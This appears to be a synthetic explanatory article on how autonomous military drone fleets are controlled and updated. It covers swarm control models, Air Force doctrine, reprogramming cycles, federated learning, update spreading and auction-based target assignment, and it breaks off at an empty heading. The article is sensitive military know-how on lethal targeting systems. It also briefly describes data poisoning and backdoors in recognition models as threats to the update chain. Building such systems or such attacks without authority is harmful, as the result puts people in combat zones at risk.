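# Centralised and distributed control of autonomous military systems, and how fleets share what they learn

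## Who decides, who learns and who releases the update

Autonomous military systems are aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels that carry out some or all of a task without a person steering them. A force with many of these systems has to decide how to control them. Under centralised control, one node collects information from all the units and sends each its instructions. Under distributed control, each unit selects its own actions using its sensors and data from nearby units. Hybrid control keeps some decisions central and others local, or switches the units to local control when their communication links fail. Links fail in war because both sides use electronic warfare, which means jamming, faking or intercepting radio signals, including those used for satellite navigation. The force also has to keep updating its systems because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and jammers.

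Swarms, groups of units that coordinate among themselves, have only recently reached the front. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, judged that they were not yet operational. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, wrote that Ukraine already uses them. These swarms are still small. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, the Ukrainian firm Swarmer had its first reported success in September 2025, when a single operator used one scout and two bombers, and it has since tested up to 25 drones together. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that carry data between drones are hard to enlarge.

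### One decoy and three layers

Suppose a scout drone flies over a treeline and its software identifies an object as a tank. The object is an inflatable dummy of a type that wasn't in the software's training images. A strike drone flies into the dummy and destroys it. Someone watching the footage notices the mistake, and the force now wants all its drones to be able to tell this type of dummy from a tank.

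The software at fault is automatic target recognition, which finds and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data. It relies on a model, a trained program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Fixing the fault means sending out an update, which is any change to units already in service, such as new weights, code, threat data or settings. The update should reach the whole fleet, meaning all units that run the same or related software, whether or not they operate together, including drones still in their crates. If the fix works, the force has achieved shared learning, which means it has changed the behaviour of many units based on what one or a few experienced.

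People and machines make decisions at three layers, and a force can assign each layer to different people or machines. Control in the moment determines where a drone goes and what it strikes while it is flying. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), which relays a report from the American news agency, describes a demonstration on a Maryland farm that illustrates how finely a force can divide this control. An operator chose the target and the moment of attack by picking out five patches of a tank on the picture from the lead drone's camera, lifting a red safety cover and pressing one button. Five small quadcopters then steered themselves over the last 200 metres, each locked on to its own patch, and hit the tank one after another with chalk in place of explosive.

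Learning happens elsewhere and usually later. Someone has to recover the footage, label the dummy tank correctly and retrain the model until it stops classifying it as a real one. A national laboratory, the manufacturer or a brigade workshop can do this. In principle, the drones can do part of it themselves through federated learning, in which each drone trains on its own data and shares only the changes to its model's weights.

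A retrained model may recognise the dummy but have become worse at recognising real tanks, so somebody has to judge it good enough before it is released. The person or office entitled to send it to the fleet holds the update authority.

These distinctions mattered little with crewed aircraft. A pilot who decides to bomb a target that turns out to be a dummy also learns from the mistake, changes his own habits and tells the rest of the squadron. With software, these steps can happen in different places, so a system can be highly distributed at one layer and highly centralised at another.

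*The American Way of Swarm* (Schuety and Will, 2018), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a simulated wargame in which a swarm of drones defends a base. A genetic algorithm developed the swarm's rules over about 780,000 games by trying many sets of rules, keeping those that scored best, recombining and varying them, and playing again. Against a baseline adversary, the trained swarm cut average damage to the base by 78 to 82 per cent compared with the same swarm before training. The drones follow local rules and have no controller in flight, but one team produced those rules in one place. If the swarm entered service and a single office approved each new set of rules, control in flight would be distributed, while learning and release would be central.

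Something close to this arrangement is on sale. Nemyx, a swarm program from the American company Auterion, runs as an application on each drone. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) reports that each drone carries on with its task if it loses the operator altogether. The drones share their positions and those of their targets, and if one is lost, another takes over its target. But they all run one company's program, and Auterion (2025) advertises that any compatible drone, whoever built it, can join the swarm through a software upgrade. The distributed swarm also has a central function. Lenta.ru's *США получат рой умных дронов-камикадзе* (2026), relaying Forbes, mentions a safeguard that switches off the whole swarm at once. Most of this is the manufacturer's description, and there is little public evidence for it. Janes (2026), also relying on Auterion's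 account, reports a live-fire test in which one operator commanded three drones against three targets.

The reverse combination, with central control but distributed learning and release, is just as possible. Brigades could fly all their drones from ground stations under tight central direction, while each brigade's technicians rewrite the recognition software after a week of poor results and install it the same night. A ministry could also let the brigades do the retraining but keep final approval for itself, or a laboratory could publish new weights and let each commander decide whether to install them.

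The layers are not wholly independent, though. If the recognition software runs on a central computer and the drones stream video to it, one change on that computer applies to every connected drone at once. If each drone runs its own copy, the force gains resilience in flight but has to distribute every update to each drone on the ground. Some manufacturers are moving towards onboard software. According to Janes, Apium's swarm software shifts the swarm's logic from a central control station to each vehicle.

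### Scharre's four models of swarm control

The usual starting point for describing real-time control is *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015), which distinguishes four models. Scharre wrote it while at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

In centralised control, the units send their sensor data to one planner, which gives each unit its own tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain that in swarm robotics the planner is normally one of the robots. If the enemy destroys it, another suitably equipped robot can take over under a fixed rule, such as choosing the one with the lowest tail number or the highest altitude. In hierarchical control, each squad leader directs a few units and takes instructions from the level above.

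Units that coordinate by consensus have no leader. They exchange messages and reach an answer by voting or by auction. In a simple auction, each drone bids for a target based on factors such as its distance and payload, the best bid wins, and the remaining drones bid for the targets that are left. In emergent coordination, the units may exchange no messages at all. Each unit reacts to what it sees its neighbours do, as starlings do, or to traces that others have left in the surroundings, as termites do when they build.

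The Russian V2U attack drone comes close to this last model. The Straits Times reports that each drone's wings are a different colour, which sets its place in the order of attack. The red drone might take the most important target and the orange drone the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target. Because the drones coordinate by sight, jamming cannot cut the link between them. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may act out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same.

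The table combines Scharre's account with what Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add on predictability and the effect of size. Its entries are reasoned judgements, not measurements.

| Model | Bandwidth | Speed | Optimality | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Highest: all data goes to the planner and orders come back | Settles on a plan quickly; every change passes through the planner | Optimal or good enough, but detailed plans go stale in a fast fight | Highest |
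| Hierarchical | High, though no single node has to reach every unit | Quick local reaction; orders take longer to get through as the swarm grows | Optimal or good enough | Lower than centralised |
| Consensus | Low, between units | Quick local reaction; agreement may take several rounds | Can approach the best answer, given time for the rounds | Low |
| Emergent | None for direct messages | Quick local reaction; a good collective answer may take many rounds | Can find very good answers, as ants find short paths, or settle for less | Lowest |

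Speed is hard to compare because writers on swarms time different things. Scharre says that central planning reaches a good plan for the whole group sooner, while decentralised units react sooner to what is in front of them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli time the interval between a human command and the swarm's action. By that measure, the centralised design tends to be slow because the planner has to turn each command into instructions for every unit. These findings are compatible. However, none of these measures shows how soon a fleet learns to stop attacking inflatable decoy tanks, and a swarm that swerves within a fraction of a second can still go on attacking them for a month.

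Real designs also mix the models. A swarm might share data by consensus and follow a leader along its route. Scharre prefers a swarm that uses bandwidth when it is available and otherwise makes decisions locally, which is a form of hybrid control.

Scharre also argues that an enemy cannot cripple or hijack a decentralised swarm as a whole, because it has no central controller, although the enemy may capture parts of it. This is persuasive for control in the moment. But decentralised control gives no protection at the release layer, where an intruder who gets into the office that sends out the weights can compromise the swarm without touching a drone.

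### Commander's intent and the Air Force formula

Soldiers argued over central and local decision-making long before drones existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from those arguments. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired outcome that leaves the method to subordinates. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) states that commanders direct "what" and "why" while subordinates devise "how". It traces the idea to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, who concluded that war had become too confused for detailed orders from the centre.

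A case from Bosnia illustrates the risk of requiring one official to approve every strike. On 12 March 1994, French troops of the UN force near Bihac came under heavy artillery fire, and two American-built A-10 attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help. Only the UN Secretary-General's special representative could approve the strike, and he spent several hours seeking a political solution. He gave approval at midnight, but the strike was cancelled because of bad weather and trouble finding the targets again.

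According to the Mitchell Institute's *Applying Centralized Command, Distributed Control, and Decentralized Execution to Modern Air Operations* (2023), the Air Force described its approach to command as "centralized control, decentralized execution" for more than 45 years. In 2021 it changed the formula to centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. Under the new formula, one senior air commander keeps overall responsibility but delegates to subordinate commanders the authority to plan and run their assigned operations. Those who carry out the missions may adapt their tasks to fit the senior commander's intent.

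The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) uses "control" to mean authority, and classes the work of a radar aircraft's crew guiding fighters on to a target as battle management. An Air Force officer who speaks of distributed control therefore means that commanders have delegated powers, while an engineer means that machines decide for themselves. The engineer's sense is the useful one for comparing swarms. Despite the newer idea of distributed control, the publication still names centralised control through the theatre's air operations centre as the preferred method.

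In the essay *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, an Air Force engineer, applies the formula to drones. He contrasts a light show, in which one computer sends every drone its position, with a flock, in which each drone follows three rules: avoid collisions, match the speed of the others and stay close to them. He argues from the design, not from a trial, that the flock can carry out a general order without a constant link.

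Drones are only partly comparable to human subordinates. A lieutenant works out how to carry out an order from training, experience and some idea of what his commander would want. In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill". They considered it feasible to order robots to go to an area, look for red things and form a boundary around them, once somebody had programmed what counted as a red thing. A drone's software determines how it carries out an order, and a thousand drones with the same weights share the same method. Whoever releases those weights has therefore made many tactical decisions in advance, and a commander who delegates to the swarm is in part delegating to the office that releases its updates. Shared weights also make common-mode failure possible, in which many units fail at once from the same cause.

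*Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026) comes closest in current military writing to separating the layers. Galey, an Air Force major, wants a force to share information closely but distribute the authority to decide. His model is RAF Fighter Command in 1940, where a network of radar stations and filter rooms gave everyone the same picture of incoming raids, while the sector stations kept the decision to send up fighters. An update fits neither category, because it travels over the network like information but works like a standing order once installed, changing what every drone will do the next time it sees an object shaped like a tank.

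### Three measures

Claims that one arrangement adapts faster, survives better or is safer from hackers often rest on evidence about different layers. Three measures distinguish these layers.

Speed of adaptation is the time from when a drone first meets the new dummy, whether or not anybody notices, until the corrected software is running across the fleet. If the steps follow one another, this is the total time taken to notice the error, recover the data, retrain the model, and test, approve and install the update. Retraining a model in an hour makes little difference if approval takes six weeks. Some units will always be in storage or out of contact, so a fair comparison also includes the share of the fleet that had the update at the end of the measured period.

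Ekelhof and Persi Paoli define resilience as a swarm's ability to continue its assigned task as conditions degrade, for instance when communications fail or some units are lost. It can be measured as performance after the loss divided by performance before. A swarm that found 40 targets an hour with its links intact and finds 30 under jamming scores 0.75. The score means little unless the kind of loss is also stated, because losing five ordinary drones is very different from losing the one that does the planning.

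Exposure to hacking is the share of a fleet that an attacker can alter, mislead or disable from a single point of entry. In a fleet of 1,000 drones divided into 50 swarms of 20, an attacker who captures one drone in a distributed swarm controls 0.1 per cent of the fleet, and can affect somewhat more if its neighbours act on false messages from it. Capturing the planner of a centralised swarm gives him 20 drones, or 2 per cent. Breaking into the office that releases updates could give him all 1,000, whether their swarms are centralised or distributed. He may not need to break in if he can corrupt the training data so that the resulting model errs, which is called data poisoning. A staged release sends the update to a small part of the fleet first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If the first batch were 50 drones and the fault appeared there, this would limit the damage to 5 per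 cent of the fleet. But a backdoor, a hidden fault that acts only when a chosen trigger appears, may give no sign in the first batch.

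## How a lesson travels from one unit to the rest

The best public record of this process comes from crewed aircraft. A US combat aircraft carries a mission data file, which lists the radars and other emitters it may meet and the countermeasures against them. When a crew meets a signal that isn't on the list, someone has to identify it and send every affected aircraft a new file. Air Combat Command, the headquarters over the US Air Force's fighter units, describes a cycle of detecting a threat's emissions, analysing their impact, reprogramming the files and fielding the changes. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida does much of this work and supports about 70 kinds of system. A drone fleet learning about an inflatable tank goes through the same steps, but it works from pictures rather than radar pulses and usually updates a model rather than a list.

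### From recording to confirmation

The lesson starts with a recording, which small drones are poorly equipped to make. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that they have little memory, computing power, electrical power and bandwidth, so they have to be selective about the data they process. A strike drone that hits the dummy also destroys its stored data, leaving the force with only the video the drone sent before impact or footage from a scout that kept watching.

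Next, a person or a program chooses what to send. Unfamiliar radar signals are easier to pick out, because a signal missing from the mission data file shows up as unknown. The dummy tank is harder to catch because the recognition software has classified it as a tank, perhaps with high confidence, and a filter that saves only doubtful cases would discard the footage. Evidence of the mistake may come later, when the target fails to burn or a second scout finds its deflated skin. A force that wants to catch such errors has to keep some confident detections too.

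Transmission is often the bottleneck. Col. Joshua Koslov, then commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, said in 2023 that the wing's data would run to terabytes and that it had no way to move them out of a combat zone fast enough, according to Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023). One terabyte takes 154 days to send at 600 kilobits a second (kbit/s), the rate that *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, 2026) uses to represent poor conditions for drones. F-35s and other aircraft therefore usually wait until they land to send their data to the reprogramming centres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. Secrecy adds to the delay, because data has to cross between networks with different levels of classification. In Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*, an Army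 colonel complains that his people spend "an inordinate amount of time" moving data between them. The 350th has tested a system that lets it analyse data from aircraft with different classification levels in one place, according to Air Combat Command.

Analysts then have to label the data. For radar, engineers work out what has changed and whether it matters enough to justify a new file. For pictures, someone draws a box around each object and names it, often in thousands of frames. Labelling errors do lasting damage. If an analyst marks twenty real tanks under camouflage nets as dummies, the retrained model may miss tanks under nets. The Swedish firm Scaleout and the French firm AI Verse propose to reduce the labour by using computer-generated images that come already labelled. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* adds that nobody has independently verified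 how much these images improve performance in the field.

Retraining can be quick. On a test flight in Nevada, an F-35 carried a model that distinguished between emitters that had been ambiguous to the aircraft. Lockheed Martin says that after the flight its engineers labelled new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight. This is the manufacturer's account, and Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the company paid for the project itself. When engineers retrain a model that recognises tanks, they mix older pictures of real tanks into the training set so that it doesn't get worse at recognising them.

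Testing is slower, because rare errors take many trials to find. If the retrained model recognises all of 100 real tanks in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.3 per cent takes about 1,000 tanks without a miss, and the pictures have to resemble those the drones will take. Engineers can also run new software alongside the old. A Lockheed Martin spokesperson told TWZ that the pilot in the F-35 test saw the output of both. The US Navy has sped up the checks on software for ships already at sea, and the admiral in charge credits automated testing and virtualised systems (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*).

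Releasing an update can take minutes or months, depending on who has authority over updates and how much proof that person wants. Engineers may also have to plan a staged release and add a digital signature so that each drone can recognise the update as genuine. In wartime the releasing office also has to rank threats. Koslov expected to meet his three-hour target only for what he called a "monster threat".

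Installation can fail even when every step up to a file's release works on time, as happened at a Red Flag exercise, one of the Air Force's large mock air wars. A unit of older fighters suffered several simulated losses to a threat that wasn't in its files. The intelligence cell sent the data to Eglin, which returned a new file in time for the next mission. The unit didn't know the file had arrived, so it flew without it and lost again. The next day it loaded the file and survived.

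That is why the cycle needs a last step, confirmation, in which each unit reports which version it is running and somebody checks that its behaviour has changed. Confirmation can be weak even for expensive aircraft. Koslov said in 2023 that Air Force inspectors had no way to assess whether an F-35's electronic warfare equipment was ready.

Published times for the whole cycle are hard to compare because they are measured from different starting points. The Air Force used to update its F-15s and B-52s once a quarter. Koslov aimed for three hours from when a crew detects a new threat, and his successor, Col. Larry Fenner, wanted to take less than three hours from the discovery of a problem, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In mid-2024 Koslov announced that more than half of the wing's systems met the three-hour deadline, which Breaking Defense took to start when the wing receives the intelligence.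 According to Aronson's *Rapid Raven 24-1*, the exercise behind his claim began with a request to update the files for one complex emitter. By then the recording, choosing and sending were supposedly over.

A test with an E-3G, a radar surveillance aircraft, came closer to timing the full loop. Over Texas, the crew recorded signals and sent them to Eglin by satellite. Henley writes in *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* that the squadron at Eglin analysed the data, made the corrections and sent back a file within an hour, for loading during the same mission. The test involved only one aircraft, and the file was a database update, the easiest kind of lesson to pass on.

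### What a force can send

A lesson can travel as a database entry, a set of images, a change to a model's weights or a piece of new code. To illustrate with round figures, a weight change for a small recognition model with 3 million weights at 4 bytes each is 12 megabytes (MB), or 96 million bits. It takes 160 seconds to send at 600,000 bits a second.

| What travels | Size | Time at 600 kbit/s | Behaviour it can change | How a person can check it |
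|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry: a radar signature, a jammed frequency, a map correction | 1 kilobyte | About 0.01 seconds | The response to one signal or place | Read it and compare it with the recording |
| New code | 1 MB for a small patch, far more for a whole program | 13 seconds for the patch | Anything the software controls | Engineers can read it, slowly |
| Weight changes | 12 MB | 160 seconds | Every judgement the model makes | Only by testing the resulting model |
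| Raw images | 1,000 MB for 500 pictures | 3.7 hours | None until someone trains on them | Look at each one; tedious in bulk |

A database entry is the smallest of the four, code and weights are larger, and images are the largest. Images have the least effect on behaviour, since they change nothing on arrival. An entry changes one response, new weights change the whole recognition function, and new code can change anything, including the way a drone checks its next update. Entries are the easiest for a person to check, followed by images and then code. Weights are the hardest, because nobody can read 3 million numbers and see which of them make a tank look like a dummy.

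An entry is easy to read, but an error in one can be dangerous. A wrong map correction can send a drone into a hill, and a wrong signature can make a whole fleet ignore a real radar. Still, an entry is the best choice whenever the lesson fits into one. An entry can hold the position of an inflatable tank, but not what it looks like. A force could send every drone the coordinates of a known dummy within the hour, which would stop them attacking it until the enemy moves it. Meanwhile, the laboratory could work on a model that recognises the type.

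### Pooling rare encounters

A fleet's great advantage over a single unit is that it flies more sorties. Suppose a drone meets the new dummy once in every 500 sorties. If it flies twice a day, it takes 250 days on average to meet one, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it takes longer than that. A fleet of 1,000 drones flying at the same rate makes 2,000 sorties a day and meets the dummy four times a day on average.

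The gap matters more when one recording isn't enough. If retraining takes 50 good recordings, the fleet collects them in 12.5 days, while the single drone would need 34 years. Similarly, Breaking Defense points out that a single jamming pod may not pick up enough examples of an unfamiliar signal to analyse it, which is why Koslov wanted to pool sensor data from around the world.

Over a 90-day update cycle, the fleet would meet the dummy about 360 more times before the fix arrived. A three-hour cycle would reduce that to less than one meeting on average, but only if a single recording were enough for the fix. Collecting 50 recordings would take 12.5 days, however fast the laboratory works, unless synthetic pictures make up the shortfall.

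The calculation also assumes that the dummies are spread evenly. If they are all in one sector, the drones there encounter them daily and the rest of the fleet never does. Pooling then helps mainly when the enemy moves the dummies or when drones move between sectors.

### Retraining at a central laboratory

In the central route, units send recordings to one centre, which labels them, retrains and tests the model, and sends every unit the same new weights. This keeps scarce people and machines in one place. Koslov saw no sense in posting reprogrammers to island airfields across the Pacific, and Breaking Defense argued in 2024 that retraining advanced algorithms took racks of servers that no aircraft pod could hold. The argument is weaker for small models. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues trained a compact object detector in a few hours on ordinary processors, without graphics chips.

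Central retraining also leaves only one version to test and confirm. Its major drawback is that units must send in raw images, the bulkiest data they transmit. At one of the wing's exercises, a squadron's deputy commander said that the data pipeline it needed and the one it could expect to have "do not match up", according to Air Combat Command.

Sending the update out to the fleet can also be slow. If a single 600 kbit/s channel serves 1,000 drones one after another, sending 12 MB to each takes 44 hours. A broadcast takes 160 seconds if every drone receives all of it, but it must be repeated for drones that are in crates or behind a hill. The whole fleet's learning also depends on a single laboratory building and a single network.

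### Federated learning and the averaging rule

Federated learning leaves the images where they are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed its standard method at Google for phones. A server sends its current weights to a random selection of the units. Each unit trains on its own data for a while and returns its new weights, or the difference from the old ones. The server combines them, a step called aggregation, and starts the next round with the result. The rule is a weighted average:

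w_new = Σ (n_k/n) w_k

Here w_k is the weight that unit k arrived at, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples for all units in the round. The server applies the rule to each weight separately.

Suppose three drones share a model, and one of its weights starts the round at 0.20. Drone A has 600 pictures, none of them of the dummy, and its weight stays at 0.20. Drone B has 300 pictures, and its weight ends at 0.30. Drone C has only 100 pictures, but some show the dummy, and training moves its weight to 0.80. Averaging the three in proportion to their picture counts gives a new weight of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.29.

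Drone C moved the weight by 0.60, and the average kept 0.06 of that. Averaging gives more weight to common experience, which suits most purposes but is a problem with a new decoy, because only a few units have met it at first. In a round with 1,000 equally busy drones, one drone's change counts for a thousandth. Later rounds can recover some of the lost change because C keeps moving the weight in the same direction, as long as the other drones' data doesn't move it back. But the server picks units at random, so if it picks a tenth of them each time, C takes part in only one round in ten on average.

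Repeated rounds also reduce the bandwidth saved. In tests by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, each unit had to send about 16 MB and receive as much in each of the ten training rounds, which would take 71 minutes in total at 600 kbit/s. Limiting connections to that speed lengthened training by 80 minutes. The tests used four rented cloud computers in place of drones, and none of them lost contact. All six authors did the work for Sherpa.ai, whose commercial platform they were testing.

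Labelling is the harder obstacle. McMahan and colleagues considered federated learning ideal where labels come from ordinary use, as when someone typing on a phone supplies the word the phone was trying to predict. A drone gets no such correction when it mistakes a rubber decoy for a tank, and because its pictures normally stay on board, the mistake has to be identified there too. An operator could mark the object on screen after the strike, or a scout could send back a few pictures for an analyst to label. Otherwise each drone trains on its own mistaken guesses, and the server averages the resulting errors into the shared model.

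Keeping images on board reduces what an enemy can intercept, though weight changes can leak information about the images that produced them. Training happens in many places, but one central server still combines the results and sends them out.

### Passing a change from unit to unit

A force can also spread a change without a server. In the simplest scheme, known as push, every unit that has the change passes it to one other unit, chosen at random, in each round. *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph* (Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser, 2020) analyses how long this takes when any unit can reach any other. Reaching all n units takes roughly log2(n) + ln(n) rounds. For 1,000 units this formula gives about 17 rounds, but the exact average is about 1.18 rounds higher, or roughly 18.

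Each term describes one phase. At first nearly every call reaches a unit without the change, so the number of informed units doubles each round, which would take it from 1 to 1,000 in ten rounds. But informed units increasingly call others that already have the change. If a share x of the fleet is uninformed, the share after the next round is about x·e^(x−1). Near the end, e^(x−1) is close to 1/e, so each round misses about 37 per cent of the remaining units. By this formula, about 370 of the 1,000 units have the change after nine rounds and 950 after thirteen, and the last fifty take about another five.

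If each round is one transfer of a 12 MB weight change at 600 kbit/s, 18 rounds take 48 minutes, compared with 44 hours for a single channel that serves the drones in turn. This assumes that hundreds of pairs can transmit at once without interfering with each other, which is difficult for small radios under jamming. The scheme is also wasteful, since the formula implies about 8,000 transmissions when 999 would be enough if each drone received the change exactly once. *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010) describes variants that need far fewer messages. It also explains that if a fixed share of randomly chosen units fails along the way, the time to inform the rest grows only by a constant factor, which makes the scheme appealing to a force that expects losses.

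A lesson can spread quickly even if each unit can't contact every other. *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) lists other networks in which the time to reach every unit still grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, among them random networks with barely enough links to stay connected. Drones, however, link to whichever others are nearby. In a line of 1,000 drones where each can reach only its immediate neighbours, a change that starts at one end needs at least 999 rounds to reach the other.

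Push suits a finished change, such as a new radar signature or a set of weights that a laboratory has already tested. A forged or faulty change spreads just as fast as a good one, so each drone has to check the change's digital signature before installing it or passing it on. Two versions may also circulate at once, and without version numbers a drone could replace the newer one with the older. To confirm that every unit has the change, the units have to send messages back.

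Units can also combine what each has learned by averaging their model weights with their neighbours'. Suppose four drones have the values 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.80 for one weight. They average in pairs and get 0.20, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.50. Each drone with 0.20 then averages with one that has 0.50, and all four reach 0.35, the average of the original values, without a server. *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2021) alternates several steps of local training with several of these exchanges. More exchanges bring the models closer together but use more bandwidth, which the paper reduces by adding compression. Under this arrangement, there is no point at which one finished model exists for somebody to test before the fleet uses it.

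### Drift, and lessons that do not carry over

Onboard learning without any sharing would avoid all this traffic, but it was still rare when Munoz's *AI development, training at the tactical edge inches towards reality* was published. The article quotes a vice president of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton as saying that the AI systems then entering US service ran their models at the front but did little training there.

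When each drone trains on its own pictures, the fleet's models drift apart. Two drones may start with identical weights, but if one spends a month over snow-covered fields and the other over a city, training moves each set of weights towards whatever reduces errors in that drone's pictures, and nothing pulls the two sets back together. After some months, a fleet of 1,000 has 1,000 slightly different models. A laboratory's test of the original model no longer predicts what any of them will do, and a weight change calculated from the original may have a different effect when added to a drone's altered weights.

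Averaging the weights of models that drones have trained separately does not reliably produce a good shared model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of models to read handwritten digits, giving each model 600 images that the other did not see. The averaged model performed badly when the pair had started from different random weights, but better than either original when they had started from the same weights. Federated averaging therefore gives every unit the same weights at the start of each round. Drones whose models have drifted apart also started from the same weights, so averaging works better for them than for models with different starting weights, but this advantage shrinks the longer they train alone.

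Sharing a lesson can be dangerous, because what is right where one unit learned it may be wrong elsewhere. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list region, weather, sensor and altitude among the things that change what a drone sees. For example, drones with heat-sensitive cameras might learn on winter nights that a real tank is warmer than its surroundings and a dummy is not. Over a desert at noon, a parked tank may be no warmer than the sand, so drones using the same rule could mistake real tanks for dummies. A drone with only a daylight camera can't apply the rule at all.

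A fleet-wide score can hide the fact that an update has made some drones worse. Suppose 300 drones work over forest and 700 over open steppe, and an update raises correct identifications in the forest from 60 to 90 per cent but lowers them on the steppe from 90 to 85. The fleet's average rises from 81 to 86.5 per cent, even though seven in ten drones now perform worse. The remedy is to record the sensor, terrain and season with every lesson, test the new model on pictures from each group, and send it only to the groups it helps. The drawback is having several versions to maintain.

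Database entries carry over more easily, because a radar transmits the same pulses whichever aircraft receives them. The 350th still has to write the same entry in different formats for different aircraft. In 2023 Koslov planned an exercise to test such a transfer, in which fighters would gather the threat data and bombers would receive the updated file.

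## What theory predicts about speed, optimality and shared faults

A force that can update every drone can make its whole fleet behave alike, and it has to decide how alike the drones should be. Simulations of group learning and calculations about shared failures can help with that decision. Real-time control involves the narrower problem of deciding which drone should attack which target.

### Assigning targets by planner and by auction

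Suppose two drones, A and B, face two targets, 1 and 2, and each drone can attack only one. Each pairing's score combines the target's value with the drone's chance of destroying it. Drone B's warhead can't get through target 2's armour, so that pairing scores zero.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 | 9 |
| Drone B | 8 | 0 |

A central planner collects all four scores and compares the two possible plans. Sending A to target 1 and B to target 2 earns 10. Swapping them earns 9 + 8 = 17, so the planner chooses the swap. Ten drones and ten targets allow about 3.6 million plans, but the planner doesn't have to list them, because standard methods find the best one in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of drones. But if each drone visits several targets in turn, the planner also has to choose the order. Finding the best plan soon takes too long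 as the number of targets grows, so even a central computer has to accept a good plan that may not be the best.

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) shows how drones can divide up targets without a planner. Each drone keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of for each target and who made it. It bids on the best target for which its own score beats the listed bid. Neighbours then exchange lists and keep the higher bid for each target. If a drone finds that it has been outbid, it bids on another target.

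In the example, both drones bid on target 1, A with 10 and B with 8. B loses, and target 2 is worth nothing to it, so the auction ends with a total of 10. A has no information showing that switching to target 2 would lower its own score by one point and let B score eight.

The auction is greedy, meaning that it always accepts the highest remaining bid, and here it scores 59 per cent of the best possible total. For problems of this kind it can't score less than half. Each accepted bid uses up one drone and one target, so it rules out at most two pairings in the best plan, one with that drone and one with that target. Neither was worth more than the accepted bid, or the auction would have accepted it first, so the best plan is worth at most twice the auction's total. The total can fall almost to half. If A scored 9.9 on target 2 and B scored 9.9 on target 1, the auction would still score 10,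 while the best plan would score 19.8.

Choi and colleagues also extended the auction to drones that each take on a list, or bundle, of targets. They proved that the drones settle on an assignment without conflicts, and that its total value is at least a known share of the best possible. The method also works when drones hold different information about the situation. But the guarantee depends on diminishing gains, meaning that the targets already assigned never make an extra target more valuable. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) gives the guaranteed share as 50 per cent and points out that many realistic tasks break this condition.

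Military tasks often break it. Suppose a depot is worth 10 points, but a drone can reach it only while another drone jams the radar beside it. Neither jamming nor attacking earns anything alone, so each drone, scoring the tasks one at a time, bids zero for both, and the auction earns nothing. A planner that scores the two tasks together immediately finds the plan that earns all 10 points.

The shortfall in the two-drone case comes instead from the greedy rule. A central computer that followed the same rule would also earn 10. Drones can do better without a central planner if they use prices. In a method that the engineer Dimitri Bertsekas devised in 1979, rival bids raise a target's price, and each bidder compares targets by their value to it minus their price. B has no alternative to target 1, so it will bid up to 8. At that price, target 1 leaves A only 2 points, so A moves to target 2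 and keeps all 9. The pair earns 17, but the method takes more rounds of bidding.

Another remedy, described in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), is for robots to bid on clusters of neighbouring targets, which keeps their routes short. On the test problems, its results were a median of 13 to 16 percentage points closer to the best possible than those of the 2009 bundle auction, and it took fewer rounds.

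Each round takes time and bandwidth. Choi and colleagues put the maximum number of rounds in a fixed network at the number of assignments multiplied by the number of links between the two most distant drones. Twenty drones with twenty targets need at most 20 rounds if every drone can communicate directly with every other. If the drones are linked in a line, a message must cross 19 links to get from one end to the other, and the limit rises to 380.

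Bidding on bundles of targets adds to the work. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes a version in which a robot that loses one target also gives up all the later targets on its route, because it scored them on the assumption that it would visit the lost one first. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) reports that, for a constellation of satellites, bidding until the normal stopping condition was met left too little computing time to schedule the observations.

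### How good the links have to be

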